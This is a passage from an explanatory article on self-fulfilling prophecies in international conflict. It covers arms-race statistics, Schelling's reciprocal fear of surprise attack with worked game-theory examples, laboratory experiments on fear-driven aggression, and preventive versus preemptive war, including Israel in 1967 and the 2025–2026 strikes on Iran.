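| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Sample's figures, which come from one of her many tests, suggest a moderate effect at most. Only 14 of the 53 disputes that followed an arms race became wars, and more than half of the 31 wars had no arms race before them. If those 53 disputes had become wars only as often as the rest, about 4 would have done so, and arms races would then account for about 10 of the wars. If preparing for war usually kept the peace, one might expect fewer wars after arms races, but none of the studies found this.

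Arms races may also be only one part of a longer process. In *Assessing the Steps to War*, Senese and Vasquez (2005) tested the idea that states with a territorial dispute become more likely to fight as they form alliances, have repeated disputes and build up arms against each other. The data fully supported this for 1816–1945 but only partly for 1946–92. In the later period, states with a great many past disputes tended to settle into a routine of confrontation short of war. *The Probability of War, 1816-1992* also found that the risk of war rose with each added factor, although alliances seemed to matter least.

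All these figures are hard to interpret because governments do not choose at random when to arm. In his review of Senese and Vasquez's later book, *The Steps to War*, Slantchev (2009) asks whether arming and forming alliances create a security dilemma or are simply what states do when they expect to fight. Aggressive leaders might also cause both the arms race and the war. The studies also have a selection problem because they begin with disputes. If a build-up frightened a rival out of starting a dispute, the peace that followed would not appear in the data.

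Sample (2016), in *Anticipating War?*, studied the history of territorial conflicts and found that states expect wars and prepare for them, but make their final preparations after relations have deteriorated. She concludes that this fits the steps-to-war account and that the anticipation is theoretically trivial. But it matters to the question of whether expecting war can help to cause it, because correct forecasts and self-fulfilling prophecies would both produce a correlation between arms races and war. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, called for research that could separate a direct effect of arms races from an indirect or spurious one.

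### Can people learn to see the other side's fear?

Experiments avoid this selection problem by randomly assigning the information or instructions people receive. If spirals arise because people don't see how their own country looks from outside, asking them to take the other side's point of view should help. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek tested this in *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (2024), using parallel survey experiments in China and the United States. They found signs of the reasoning behind the security dilemma among the public in both countries. But the effect of taking the other side's perspective depended on what people already believed, and it could make them more hostile. This makes sense, since people who see the rival as an aggressor will imagine it planning aggression.

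Other studies are somewhat more encouraging. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025) reanalyzed surveys and experiments from China and the United States on the South China Sea dispute, and found that taking the other side's perspective reduced support for escalation. However, little of the reduction came from people's views of the security dilemma, and nationalism was consistently associated with more hawkish views. *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes* reports three waves of an experiment with 6,292 people. Prompting them to consider another country's point of view modestly raised support for international agreements, but only among those with weak ties to a political party. The agreements concerned climate change and nuclear proliferation, so the study is weak evidence of how people would react to a rival's new missiles.

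Most of these participants were ordinary members of the public, who do not decide whether their country arms. *The Damocles Delusion* includes evidence on elites, who are closer to such decisions. It combines experiments in the United States and China with a survey of Russian elites and an analysis of texts by American foreign policy elites during the Cold War, and finds that feeling powerful makes people see more threat. If this holds for leaders generally, a government that arms to feel safer may end up more afraid of its rival, even if the rival does nothing in response.

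## Fear of surprise attack as a game

Two governments in an arms race have years to discover that they have misread each other, but a surprise attack may leave them only minutes. Fear of such an attack can start a war even between governments that understand each other quite well. The American economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because the other might shoot first, and each knows that the other is thinking the same.

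Schelling reprinted the paper in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He wanted to know whether two people who reasoned perfectly well could end up shooting because "he thinks we shall; so he will; so we must".

### A worked example

Suppose that states A and B must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to wait or strike. The numbers show how good each result is, first for A and then for B.

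| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 10, 10 | −10, 6 |
| **A strikes** | 6, −10 | −4, −4 |

Peace is the best result for both. If A is sure that B will wait, A should wait too, because 10 is better than 6. If A is sure that B will strike, A should strike, because −4 is better than −10. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both wait and one in which both strike. In an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing its own choice alone.

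Now suppose A thinks B will strike with probability p. Waiting is worth 10(1 − p) − 10p, or 10 − 20p, to A on average. Striking is worth 6(1 − p) − 4p, or 6 − 10p. Striking is better when p is above 0.4. At p = 0.45, A strikes even though it thinks B probably won't. If B reasons the same way, both states strike, as each feared the other would, although neither wanted a war.

The threshold depends on how much A loses from each of the two possible mistakes. If A strikes a rival that would have waited, it gets 6 points instead of 10, a loss of 4. If A waits and the rival strikes, it gets −10 instead of −4, a loss of 6. The threshold is therefore 4/(4 + 6), or 0.4. Schelling gives the same rule in a more general form.

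Governments can be more patient if being struck first does less harm. Suppose a state's payoff from being struck first is −6 instead of −10. Waiting by mistake then loses it only 2 points, so the threshold rises to 4/(4 + 2), or about 0.67. A government could reduce the harm by hiding its missiles or putting them in strong shelters. Schelling compared the effect to a gunfight in which both men are certain to live long enough to shoot back with good aim, so neither gains much by drawing first. He argued that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 per cent chance of surviving an attack.

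A state may also gain by making itself worse at surprise attack. If striking a waiting rival were worth 2 instead of 6, the threshold in the original game would be 8/14, or about 0.57. Schelling compared the two states to business partners who don't quite trust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

### Does fear feed on itself?

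Schelling expected the two sides' fears to reinforce each other, but in his first model they did not. He assumed that each side had some chance of attacking even when waiting would have been better for it, perhaps through an accident or because its leader wanted war. He also assumed that both sides knew both probabilities.

In the original example, suppose each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking in this way. This is below the 40 per cent threshold, so neither side will strike in self-defence. Each can work out that the other won't, so the chance stays at 20 per cent. If B's chance is 45 per cent instead, A will strike first, and B, foreseeing this, will strike too. Fear therefore either leaves the danger unchanged or makes war certain.

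Fear does build up gradually if people become more likely to shoot as they become more nervous. Suppose each man in the house has a 10 per cent chance of shooting when he feels no fear, plus half the chance he thinks the other has of shooting. Once each has taken the other's fear into account, each has a 20 per cent chance of shooting. If each adds eight-tenths of the other's chance instead of half, the figure is 50 per cent, and if each adds nine-tenths, both are certain to shoot.

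A calm government could behave similarly if it relied on an imperfect warning system. Its radar operators might mistake a seagull for an enemy aircraft, or the reverse. As the government becomes more afraid of attack, it will accept weaker evidence that one has begun, which makes it more likely to launch its own forces by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and lowers its own standard of evidence.

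Both sides would be better off if they agreed to wait for stronger evidence, but neither could easily check the other's instructions to its operators. Schelling therefore thought that the richer side might do well to pay to improve its rival's warning system.

### When each side's motives are hidden

Unlike Schelling's calm players, who know exactly how dangerous the other side is, real governments have to guess. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that this uncertainty can make even rational fears build on each other.

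In one model, two governments each decide whether to build a new weapon. Each knows how large the financial, political and moral drawbacks of building would be for itself, but not for its rival. A government that builds alone makes a small gain, and one that goes without the weapon while its rival builds suffers a large loss. For a few governments, the drawbacks are so small that they would build whatever they expected their rival to do.

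Suppose that the gain is 0.4, the loss is 10, and every cost between 0 and 8 is equally likely. A government that thinks its rival will build with probability p should build if its own cost is below 0.4 + 9.6p. The 5 per cent of governments with costs below 0.4 build in any case. The 5 per cent chance of facing one of them leads every government with a cost below 0.88 to build, which raises the share that build to 11 per cent. An 11 per cent chance raises it to 18 per cent, and the share then rises to 27, 37, 50, 65, 82 and finally 100 per cent, even though 95 per cent of governments think the best result is for nobody to build.

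The process can stop before every government builds if low costs are rarer. If costs run from 0 to 12, some governments would rather go without the weapon than match their rival, and the share that builds settles at about 17 per cent. Baliga and Sjöström find that, however small the gain from building alone, everyone builds if F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible cost c. Here F(c) is the share of governments with costs of c or less, and d is the loss from being without the weapon when the rival has it. This result also requires each government to be unsure of the other's cost. If everyone knew one government's cost, and it was not very low, there would again be an equilibrium in which the two usually stayed at peace.

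Few leaders would follow eight steps of this reasoning, so peace would probably break down less completely than the model predicts. But the model shows that a very small chance of facing a hostile government can matter a great deal, even when everyone is thinking clearly.

### When talk helps

Talk can sometimes stop this process, even though hostile governments also have reason to sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström let each government call itself a hawk or a dove before deciding whether to build, and find an equilibrium that works like this:

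- The most hostile governments call themselves doves, hoping their rival will stay unarmed, and then build.
- Most governments have high costs. They call themselves doves and mean it.
- Governments with fairly low costs mainly want to avoid being caught out, so they call themselves hawks.

If both governments call themselves hawks, both hold back, since each has shown that it is not one of those that always build. If one calls itself a hawk and the other a dove, both build. If both call themselves doves, they hold back unless one is lying. The talk works because the fairly tough governments call themselves hawks, which keeps their fear of the most hostile governments from spreading to everyone else. If hostile governments are rare enough, nearly every pair consists of two honest doves, and the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero.

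Honest doves sometimes suffer for their trust. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Hitler, who in 1935 signed a naval agreement limiting the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one without intending to keep it. Talk also doesn't help if the advantage of striking first is so large that a government would attack a rival it knew to be peaceful.

*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) distinguishes three problems. Mistrust is doubt about a rival's nature, misperception is seeing its actions imperfectly, and misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the rival has seen or how far it trusts you. Exchanging peaceful messages can reduce mistrust, but it can't prevent a false alarm caused by a radar operator misreading a screen.

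### Why a public message is more dangerous

A warning that both governments hear can do much more damage than the same warning given to only one. In the milder example above, where about 17 per cent of governments build, each percentage point that A adds to its estimate of B's chance of building raises A's own chance by 0.8 of a point. If only A hears a report that makes it think B is 5 points more likely to build, A's chance rises by 4 points, and B does not react because it has heard nothing.

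Now suppose both governments hear a report that makes each think the other is 5 percentage points more likely to build, and each knows the other has heard it. Each government's chance of building rises by 4 points, as before. But each expects the other to react this way, so its own chance rises by another 3.2 points, then by 2.56, and so on. The total increase is 4/(1 − 0.8), or 20 points, which raises each government's chance of building from about 17 to 37 per cent.

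People who want a conflict can take advantage of this fear. Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* gives the example of the militants who attacked the Indian parliament in December 2001, and says that Pakistan's intelligence agency sponsored them. India mobilized, and Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, who had been trying to suppress militant groups, moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one.

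In one model, a provocateur in country A wants A's leader to act aggressively and knows how the leader is leaning. The provocateur sends a public message only when the leader is wavering, meaning the leader would stay peaceful if left alone but would fight if B seemed likely to. B's leader concludes from the message that A is about to turn hostile and prepares to fight, and A's leader then does the same. The message works only because B hears it, since A's leader already knows everything the provocateur knows.

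Both countries are worse off even when the provocateur stays quiet. The silence shows that A's leader is not wavering, and a wavering leader would have kept the peace. A's leader is therefore more likely to be hostile, so both sides become somewhat more aggressive than they would be without a provocateur.

The two leaders can't simply agree to ignore provocations, because even a leader planning to attack would urge the other to stay calm. A leader who does not respond may also look weak at home.

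### Small differences of opinion

Peace may be fragile even if neither side thinks the other is hostile by nature. Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, study two groups that have slightly different private estimates of how much peace is worth. They distinguish two motives for attacking. The predatory motive is what a group gains by attacking a peaceful rival, which in the original worked example is 6 − 10, or −4. The preemptive motive is what it gains by attacking a rival that is also attacking, which in the same example is −4 − (−10), or 6.

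If both sides know exactly what peace is worth, peace can last whenever the predatory motive is below zero. But if their estimates differ even very slightly, and the two sides are equally strong, peace can last only if the predatory and preemptive motives add up to less than zero. In the original example they add up to 2, so peace breaks down. If the payoff from being struck first is −6 instead of −10, the preemptive motive falls to 2, the total is −2, and peace can last.

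Tiny differences matter this much because some governments are almost undecided about whether to attack. Such a government can't tell whether its rival values peace slightly more or less than it does, so it has to put the chance of being attacked at about one half. If its threshold is 0.4, it will strike. A government that values peace slightly more will expect this and strike too, and so on. Peace therefore survives only if the threshold is above one half, as it is at 0.67.

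By this reasoning, making war more destructive can also make it more likely, so deterrence is less reassuring. If both sides in the safer game acquire new weapons, striking a waiting rival might be worth 5 instead of 6, fighting when both strike −5 instead of −4, and being struck first −12 instead of −6. War is now worse for both sides, and the predatory motive has fallen to −5, but the preemptive motive has risen to 7, so the total is 2 again.

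Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that this could explain why nuclear weapons seemed to keep the peace in the Cold War while semi-automatic weapons fuelled civil wars in Africa. If both sides would be destroyed whoever went first, neither would gain by preempting. But this assumes that a first strike could not destroy the other side's nuclear weapons, and Schelling worried that it could.

They also find that unequal strength can help keep the peace. The stronger side has little to fear from a surprise attack, and the weaker side gains little by launching one. But the weaker side must still be strong enough to deter an unprovoked attack.

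### Experiments with real money

Laboratory experiments suggest that many people will attack out of fear alone. In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) gave each player in a pair 1,500 yen and a button that they could press within 60 seconds. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen, cost the other player 1,000 yen and disabled the other player's button. If nobody pressed, both kept all their money. Almost half the players pressed. When only one player in each pair had a working button, and so had nothing to fear, 1 of 26 pressed it.

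The players who pressed were making a reasonable bet. If the two players are equally quick, pressing earns 1,400 yen against someone who waits and an average of 950 yen against someone who presses, while waiting earns 1,500 and 500 yen in the same cases. Pressing is therefore better when the chance that the other player will press is above 100/(100 + 450), or about 18 per cent. The rate of pressing among players with nothing to fear was only about 4 per cent, too low to justify pressing. Fear of the other players raised the rate enough to justify that fear, so the experiment comes close to producing a self-fulfilling prophecy.

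A replication with 176 Japanese students, *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), used smaller stakes. Each player started with 1,000 yen, and a player who was struck lost 500. By the same calculation, pressing was worthwhile only if the other player had more than about a 33 per cent chance of pressing. Only 19.3 per cent pressed. This fits the idea that people strike less when being struck does less harm, although the two studies also differed in their participants and time limits.

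In both studies, the researchers also divided people into groups by trivial preferences, such as whether they liked paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, but this made little difference to how often they attacked. In the first study, players attacked members of the other group 32 per cent of the time and members of their own group 29 per cent. In the second, both figures were 19.3 per cent. Real rivals have a history that these groups lacked, so the result shows only that fear of attack can arise without such a history.

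The same fear appears in a longer game. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) had pairs of players build up earnings over many rounds. In any round, a player could "deactivate" the other, who then lost all earnings so far, could earn much less afterwards and could not strike back. Abbink and de Haan found no pure nastiness but a strong fear of it, and found that mutual trust could considerably reduce hostility.

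Experiments with groups have given mixed results. Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk (2015), in *What Makes People Go to War?*, found that people attacked preemptively to protect their own group, and that removing the threat from the other group led to "full peace". Song (2023), in *Preemptive Strikes or not*, tested a group version of the button game and found that the threat of attack made people feel intense fear and hope but did not change how often they struck first.

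The button game also makes striking first unusually attractive, because a player who presses first is completely safe from retaliation. Few governments could count on that, especially against a rival with nuclear weapons. Governments can also talk to each other, which the players could not.

### Why don't states bargain instead?

Two states that both expect to lose by fighting should be able to find an agreement that leaves each better off. *Bargaining and War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2013) notes that this seems to rule out war between perfectly rational states. The argument assumes that each side knows all the relevant facts and that they can freely compensate each other. In the original worked example, an agreement to wait would enforce itself if both sides were sure the numbers were right, since neither would gain by breaking it. Doubt about the other side's motives makes such an agreement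 unsafe.

The political scientist James Fearon examined the objection in 1995. As Chassang and Padro i Miquel summarize his result, rational states will fight only if they have private information, if they are quarrelling over something they cannot divide, or if they cannot commit themselves to keeping an agreement. A first-strike advantage can create a commitment problem of this kind. (Shifts in power over time can create another, which leads to preventive war.)

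Suppose two equal states are dividing territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If attacking first gives a state a 70 per cent chance of winning everything, each can expect 60 (70 − 10) from a surprise attack. No division of the territory can give both states 60. Both would prefer an even split, worth 50 to each, to a war in which neither had the advantage of surprise, worth only 40. But neither could trust the other not to attack once they had agreed to the split.

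If attacking first gave only a 55 per cent chance of winning, each state could expect 45 from a surprise attack, and any division that gave each at least 45 would be safe. In general, a safe division exists only if the advantage of striking first is no larger than the combined costs of war. This advantage is the chance of winning after striking first minus the chance of winning after being struck, multiplied by what is at stake. It is 40 in the first case and 10 in the second, and the combined costs are 20 in both. Even a first-strike advantage smaller than the combined costs narrows the range of safe divisions, so a state that misjudges its rival is more likely to demand too much.

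*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) reaches a similar result by starting from bargaining. When war would do each side little harm and the first-mover advantage is large, each side becomes more aggressive if it expects the other to be. Under other conditions, the same expectation makes it more likely to back down. Nuclear war would be extremely destructive, so by this argument mutual fear is most dangerous between nuclear powers when leaders believe that striking first would protect them from most of the retaliation.

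## Preventive war

A government that expects to be weaker in future may start a war now, even if nobody is about to attack it. Suppose state A is growing stronger than state B. A could promise never to use its future strength against B, and both might prefer that promise to a war. But as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both know that B couldn't hold A to the promise once A was dominant. B may therefore attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

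### A promise nobody can enforce

Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), treated preventive war as a commitment problem, like the one that a first-strike advantage can create. Suppose that A and B share territory worth 100 and are equally strong today, and that each would lose 5 by fighting, whoever won. If B fights now, it has an even chance of winning everything, so it can expect 45 (50 − 5). In ten years A will have a 70 per cent chance of winning, and B could then expect only 25 from a war (30 − 5). A could then demand a division that leaves B with barely more than 25, so B does better by fighting now.

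Fearon stresses that a declining state such as B fights because "it fears the peace it will have to accept", not because it fears being attacked. In his account, Americans fought Iraq after it seized Kuwait in 1990 to stop it from gaining enough oil to put pressure on them later. They did not expect Iraq to invade the United States. Neither side in Fearon's model misjudges the other, whereas states in the spiral model do.

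Small or slow changes in strength need not lead to war, because A can compensate B by giving it more of the territory today. If the change is large and rapid, even handing over everything today may not be enough. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simple condition for two patient states whose relative strength is about to change once:

Δ(1 − d) > d

Here Δ is the rise in A's chance of winning, and d is the share of the prize that fighting would destroy. If A's chance rises by 20 percentage points, B fights if war would destroy a tenth of the prize (0.18 > 0.10) but not if it would destroy a fifth (0.16 < 0.20).

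Powell finds the same mechanism behind preemptive attacks. A government that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which immediately shifts power towards the rival. Fearon also describes a partial remedy, in which the rising state gives up or limits some source of its new strength.

### When the forecast decides

In Fearon's model, the rising state is certain to exploit its strength, but real rising states are less predictable. Britain did not fight the United States when American power overtook its own at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to stop them from getting nuclear weapons. Levy argues that a declining state is more likely to strike if it expects the rising state to use its new advantage to wage or threaten war.

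Suppose B thinks A might be content with an even split permanently. For B, lasting peace is worth 50, war now 45 and war later 25. If B puts the chance of a later war at q, waiting is worth 50(1 − q) + 25q, or 50 − 25q. B prefers to fight now if q is above 0.2, because waiting is then worth less than 45.

| B's forecast of a later war | Value of waiting | Value of war now | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
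| 10% | 47.50 | 45 | Wait |
| 19% | 45.25 | 45 | Wait |
| 21% | 44.75 | 45 | Fight |
| 40% | 40.00 | 45 | Fight |

When B's estimate of the chance of a later war rises from 19 to 21 per cent, only B's opinion changes. A has the same army and intentions, and the war would be just as costly. At 21 per cent B attacks, even though it thinks lasting peace is almost four times as likely as a later war. Giving in to A's demands later would also leave B with about 25, so a forecast that A will make threats has the same effect as a forecast that it will attack.

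In general, the threshold is the value of peace minus the value of war now, divided by the value of peace minus the value of war later. If war now were worth only 30 to B, the threshold would rise to 80 per cent, and B would attack only if it thought a later war very likely. But if A noticed B's hostility and armed faster, so that a later war was worth only 15 to B, the threshold would fall to about 14 per cent. If B had put the chance of a later war at 18 per cent and decided to wait, it would now attack.

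Richard Betts, in *Striking First* (2003), argues that leaders can almost never be sure enough that a war is inevitable to justify starting it. In the early 1950s the American Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, and others favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but Stalin died within a few years. In the 1960s American officials considered destroying China's nuclear facilities, but early in the next decade President Nixon's diplomacy made China a tacit ally.

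Waiting turned out well in these cases. Betts accepts that 1936 is a harder case, because France might have prevented the Second World War by attacking when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland. But nobody at the time considered another war inevitable, so a French government would have needed a much gloomier forecast than it had.

### How common are preventive motives?

Levy, who wrote *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), still prefers to speak of a preventive motive rather than of preventive war as a type of war. Historians have found preventive reasoning in decisions to go to war from as long as nearly three thousand years ago, but Levy can think of no war for which it was a sufficient cause. In 1914, for example, German leaders feared Russia's growing army, but historians disagree about how much that fear contributed to the war.

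The historian A. J. P. Taylor, quoted by Fearon, wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". In a 2025 episode of The International Security Podcast, the political scientist Barry Posen discussed his argument that Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was preventive. On this view, Western military cooperation with Ukraine convinced Vladimir Putin that he had little time left to keep the country out of NATO. However, leaders who want to conquer a neighbour also have reason to say they are preventing a threat.

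Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, tried to measure how often wars are preemptive or preventive without relying on leaders' statements. He took the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997 and counted a war as preemptive or preventive if a state content with the status quo attacked one that wanted to change it. His best estimate was 29 per cent, or about 23 wars, with a range of 19 to 33 per cent depending on the coding. He could not separate preemptive wars from preventive ones, because the databases do not record how soon the attacker expected to be attacked.

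Lindley's coding may also capture motives other than prevention. The attackers in these wars had on average less than half the power of the states they attacked, and Levy thinks that weaker states rarely start preventive wars against stronger rivals whose lead is growing. Some of Lindley's attackers may have been desperate for other reasons.

Most of this research covers only the declining state. Levy and William Mulligan (2017) examined the rising state's response in *Shifting Power, Preventive Logic, and the Response of the Target*, a study of Germany and Russia before the First World War. That response matters a great deal, since the rising state could hold back to avoid provoking an attack or arm faster to prepare for one.

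### Reiter's count of preemptive wars

Preemptive wars appear to be much rarer than preventive ones. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter counted a war as preemptive only if the attacker struck mainly because it expected to be attacked soon. He found three such wars since 1816: the First World War, China's intervention in the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on its neighbours in 1967.

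Even these three are open to dispute. Betts accepts that China feared an American attack once American troops had reached its border, but thinks one would almost certainly not have come. China may also have worried less about an attack than about having a hostile army on its border for years to come, which would make its motive partly preventive.

Other writers define preemption much more broadly. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a report for the Pentagon, calls the American project to build an atomic bomb a "preemptive race" against Nazi Germany. Under a definition that broad, preemption would be common, but the term would no longer distinguish an attack from an arms programme.

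Reiter's count is good evidence that wars seldom begin in the way Schelling's householder and burglar start shooting. The low count could also mean that fear of war makes leaders more careful, as it seems to have done in the Cuban missile crisis. But it is weak evidence that fear of attack is harmless, because a count of three wars doesn't show how often such fear leads to war. If leaders had seriously expected an attack within days in only ten crises since 1816, and three of those had ended in preemptive war, such fear would be very dangerous. The count also leaves out wars to which fear contributed earlier, by causing an arms race or making a quarrel harder to settle.

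Fear of losing the chance to strike first can also make diplomacy harder. In the autumn of 1950, China needed surprise to defeat the American-led forces in Korea. A clear ultimatum would have alerted them, so China hid the size of its army and gave only an indirect warning in the weeks before its main attack. American leaders were therefore unsure until the last moment whether China would fight with a large force.

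### Israel in 1967

Israel's attack on 5 June 1967 is the example of preemption that scholars most often accept. Over the previous three weeks Egypt had moved tens of thousands of troops into the Sinai peninsula and closed the Strait of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Defence agreements also linked Egypt, Syria and Jordan. The Israeli air force then destroyed about 80 per cent of the three countries' warplanes on the ground.

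The Israeli cabinet declared that the three Arab armies were deployed for an attack that threatened Israel's existence. It ordered a strike aimed at "liberating Israel from encirclement and preventing assault by the United Arab Command". The strike was thus meant to end a lasting condition, encirclement, as well as to prevent an assault that might have been days away.

Betts considers Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt the only clearly justified preemptive war he can find. Israel was small enough for an Arab offensive to cut it apart. It had to call up its reserves to match the Arab armies, but could not keep them away from their jobs for long without wrecking its economy. The war therefore looks partly preventive, because Israel would have grown weaker by waiting even if Egypt had done nothing.

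Kurtulus (2007), in *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"*, rejects the label. He sets three conditions for a preemptive war:

- The two sides are in an acute crisis, with their forces on high alert.
- Both have offensive weapons that the other could destroy.
- Their offensive strength is roughly equal.

Kurtulus argues that the 1967 war did not meet all the conditions for a preemptive war. The last condition seems too strict, since a weaker state may have the most to fear from being struck first. He also excludes attacks launched in the mistaken belief that the enemy was about to strike, which he calls unintentional wars, so by his definition a preemptive war could never be a self-fulfilling prophecy.

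It remains uncertain whether Egypt was going to attack. Its troops entered Sinai in full public view, which makes a planned surprise attack less likely. Menachem Begin, a minister in the 1967 cabinet, said in 1982 that the Egyptian deployment did not prove that President Nasser was about to attack. As E-International Relations recounts, the historian Roland Popp goes further and argues that Israeli leaders saw the blockade as an opportunity. But they could have seen an opportunity and still been afraid, and the speed of Israel's victory does not show that they were confident of it beforehand.

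Israeli leaders' expectation of war in 1956 may have helped to cause the 1967 crisis. Israel attacked Egypt in 1956, after Egypt arranged to buy Czech weapons. Levy says that Israeli leaders' belief in an inevitable "second round" of war strengthened their motive to act. Betts thinks the campaign did nothing to reduce the long-term threat and, if anything, embittered Egypt and encouraged what it did in 1967, which would make the leaders' belief partly self-fulfilling. Karsh (2017), in *Rethinking the Six-Day War*, holds instead that Arab rejection of a Jewish state made another war inevitable, which would mean the belief was simply correct.

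### The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran could build a nuclear weapon within a year, perhaps within months. This is a preventive argument because it concerns what Iran would later be able to do. Years earlier, Levy had listed Israeli debates about Iran's nuclear programme as an example. He considers a rival getting close to nuclear weapons the clearest case of a limited change in strength that can provoke an attack.

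That March, American intelligence agencies had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, although its stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without one. An Israeli leader could accept this assessment and still fear that Iran's leaders would later decide to build one.

The case for a preventive attack required predicting both that Iran would build a weapon and that it would then use its new strength against Israel. Suppose a government puts the chance of the first at 60 per cent and the chance of the second, if Iran has the weapon, at 30 per cent. The combined chance is 18 per cent, just below the threshold in the worked example, but raising the second figure to 35 per cent brings it to 21 per cent, just above the threshold.

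Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, this time jointly, and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Israel's defence ministry announced a "preemptive strike", according to Just Security's *Iran, Israel and the United States at War*, but Asia Pacific Report's *Neither preemptive nor legal* (2026) says Israel called it "preventive". Space War reported that the White House cited the "cumulative effect of various direct threats" and the president's feeling that Iran posed an imminent threat. But Middle East Eye's *Are US-Israeli strikes on Iran legal under international law* says that neither American intelligence nor the UN's nuclear inspectors had found evidence that Iran was pursuing a nuclear weapon.

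Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* examines a different reason, given by the American Secretary of State, Marco Rubio. He said that Israel was about to attack Iran and that Iran would probably respond by hitting American bases, so the United States had to strike first. This follows the logic of preemption, but the Iranian attack he predicted depended on an Israeli attack that the United States might have prevented. An opinion article in Fair Observer calls the argument circular for this reason. Iran's retaliation against Israel and American allies in the region fits Rubio's forecast, but it is not evidence of what Iran would have done if nobody had attacked it.

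Lawyers disagreed about the 2026 attack, partly because they applied different tests. The UN Charter forbids force unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is defending itself against an armed attack (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Some lawyers think a state may also strike first against an imminent attack. They usually rely on a standard from a dispute over the *Caroline*, a ship that British forces destroyed in American territory in 1837. Under this standard, the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

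The Jerusalem Institute of Justice's *The February 28 Joint Kinetic Operation and the Exercise of Preemptive Self-Defense* (2026) argued that the U.S.-Israeli attack on Iran was lawful because the Iranian threat was imminent. Lawfire's *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) argued that if the United States was already in an armed conflict with Iran, it did not have to show that a new attack was coming. However, Susan Breau, a British legal expert quoted in The Times of Israel's *To some, legally problematic strikes on Iran clear a higher bar*, saw no evidence of an imminent Iranian threat. Mary Ellen O'Connell of the University of Notre Dame said in Daily Sabah's *US President Trump's strikes on Iran breach international law* that the attack had no legal justification.

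Apart from Rubio's argument, the public evidence in both years fits a preventive motive much better than a preemptive one. It does not show whether Iran would eventually have built a nuclear weapon or used one to threaten Israel. It is also unclear whether such attacks make a nuclear-armed rival less likely. After the 2025 bombing, President Trump said it had obliterated Iran's main enrichment sites, but the White House cited Iran's alleged nuclear efforts again eight months later. Iraq learned to enrich uranium within a decade of Israel's 1981 attack on its Osirak reactor, and Betts finds it hard to tell whether the attack slowed the Iraqi weapons programme or spurred it on.

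## Predictions of inevitable war in international relations theory

A government that thinks a later war is likely may start one now. That expectation may come partly from scholars, generals and officials who predict wars in public. Some political scientists argue that such predictions, and even general theories of how states behave, can be partly self-fulfilling.

### How strangers become enemies

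The political scientist Alexander Wendt made an influential version of this argument in 1992. He imagined two states meeting for the first time, both wanting to survive and neither wanting to conquer anyone. One of them makes a gesture, such as advancing or laying down its weapons. The other has to guess what the gesture means and respond, and the first state then has to interpret that response. Both states learn to expect threats and to make them if the early gestures seem threatening, or to relax if they seem friendly.

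Wendt compared this to first contact with aliens. People would be on their guard but would have no basis for assuming an attack was coming. They would react differently to one ship that seemed to come in peace than to a thousand ships that destroyed New York.

In the spiral model, two peaceful states misread each other but continue to want only security. Wendt went further, arguing that states partly learn what they want from how others treat them. If a state's neighbours treat it as an enemy, it may become one, making their belief true. This fits Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy, except that the belief changes the state's aims as well as its actions.

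Wendt accepted that a single aggressive state could force all the others to arm. But he denied that the mere possibility of one would do so, because people usually act on probabilities rather than the worst case. This seems too optimistic, because in Baliga and Sjöström's model governments act on probabilities, and a 5 per cent chance of meeting a hostile one can still make them all arm.

*An Ontological Review of Wendt's 'Anarchy Is What States Make of It'*, published by E-International Relations, objects that Wendt's thought experiment takes for granted the two actors whose formation it is supposed to explain. Wendt later wrote about cultures of anarchy, and his *Social Theory of International Politics* has a section on culture as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Another critic, Fiammenghi, thinks it highly unlikely that all the states in a system would ever share the same norms, and finds no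 historical evidence that they have. Real rivals also nearly always have a history, so the thought experiment shows that enmity can be learned, but not how much of any present enmity began that way.

### Theories that make themselves true

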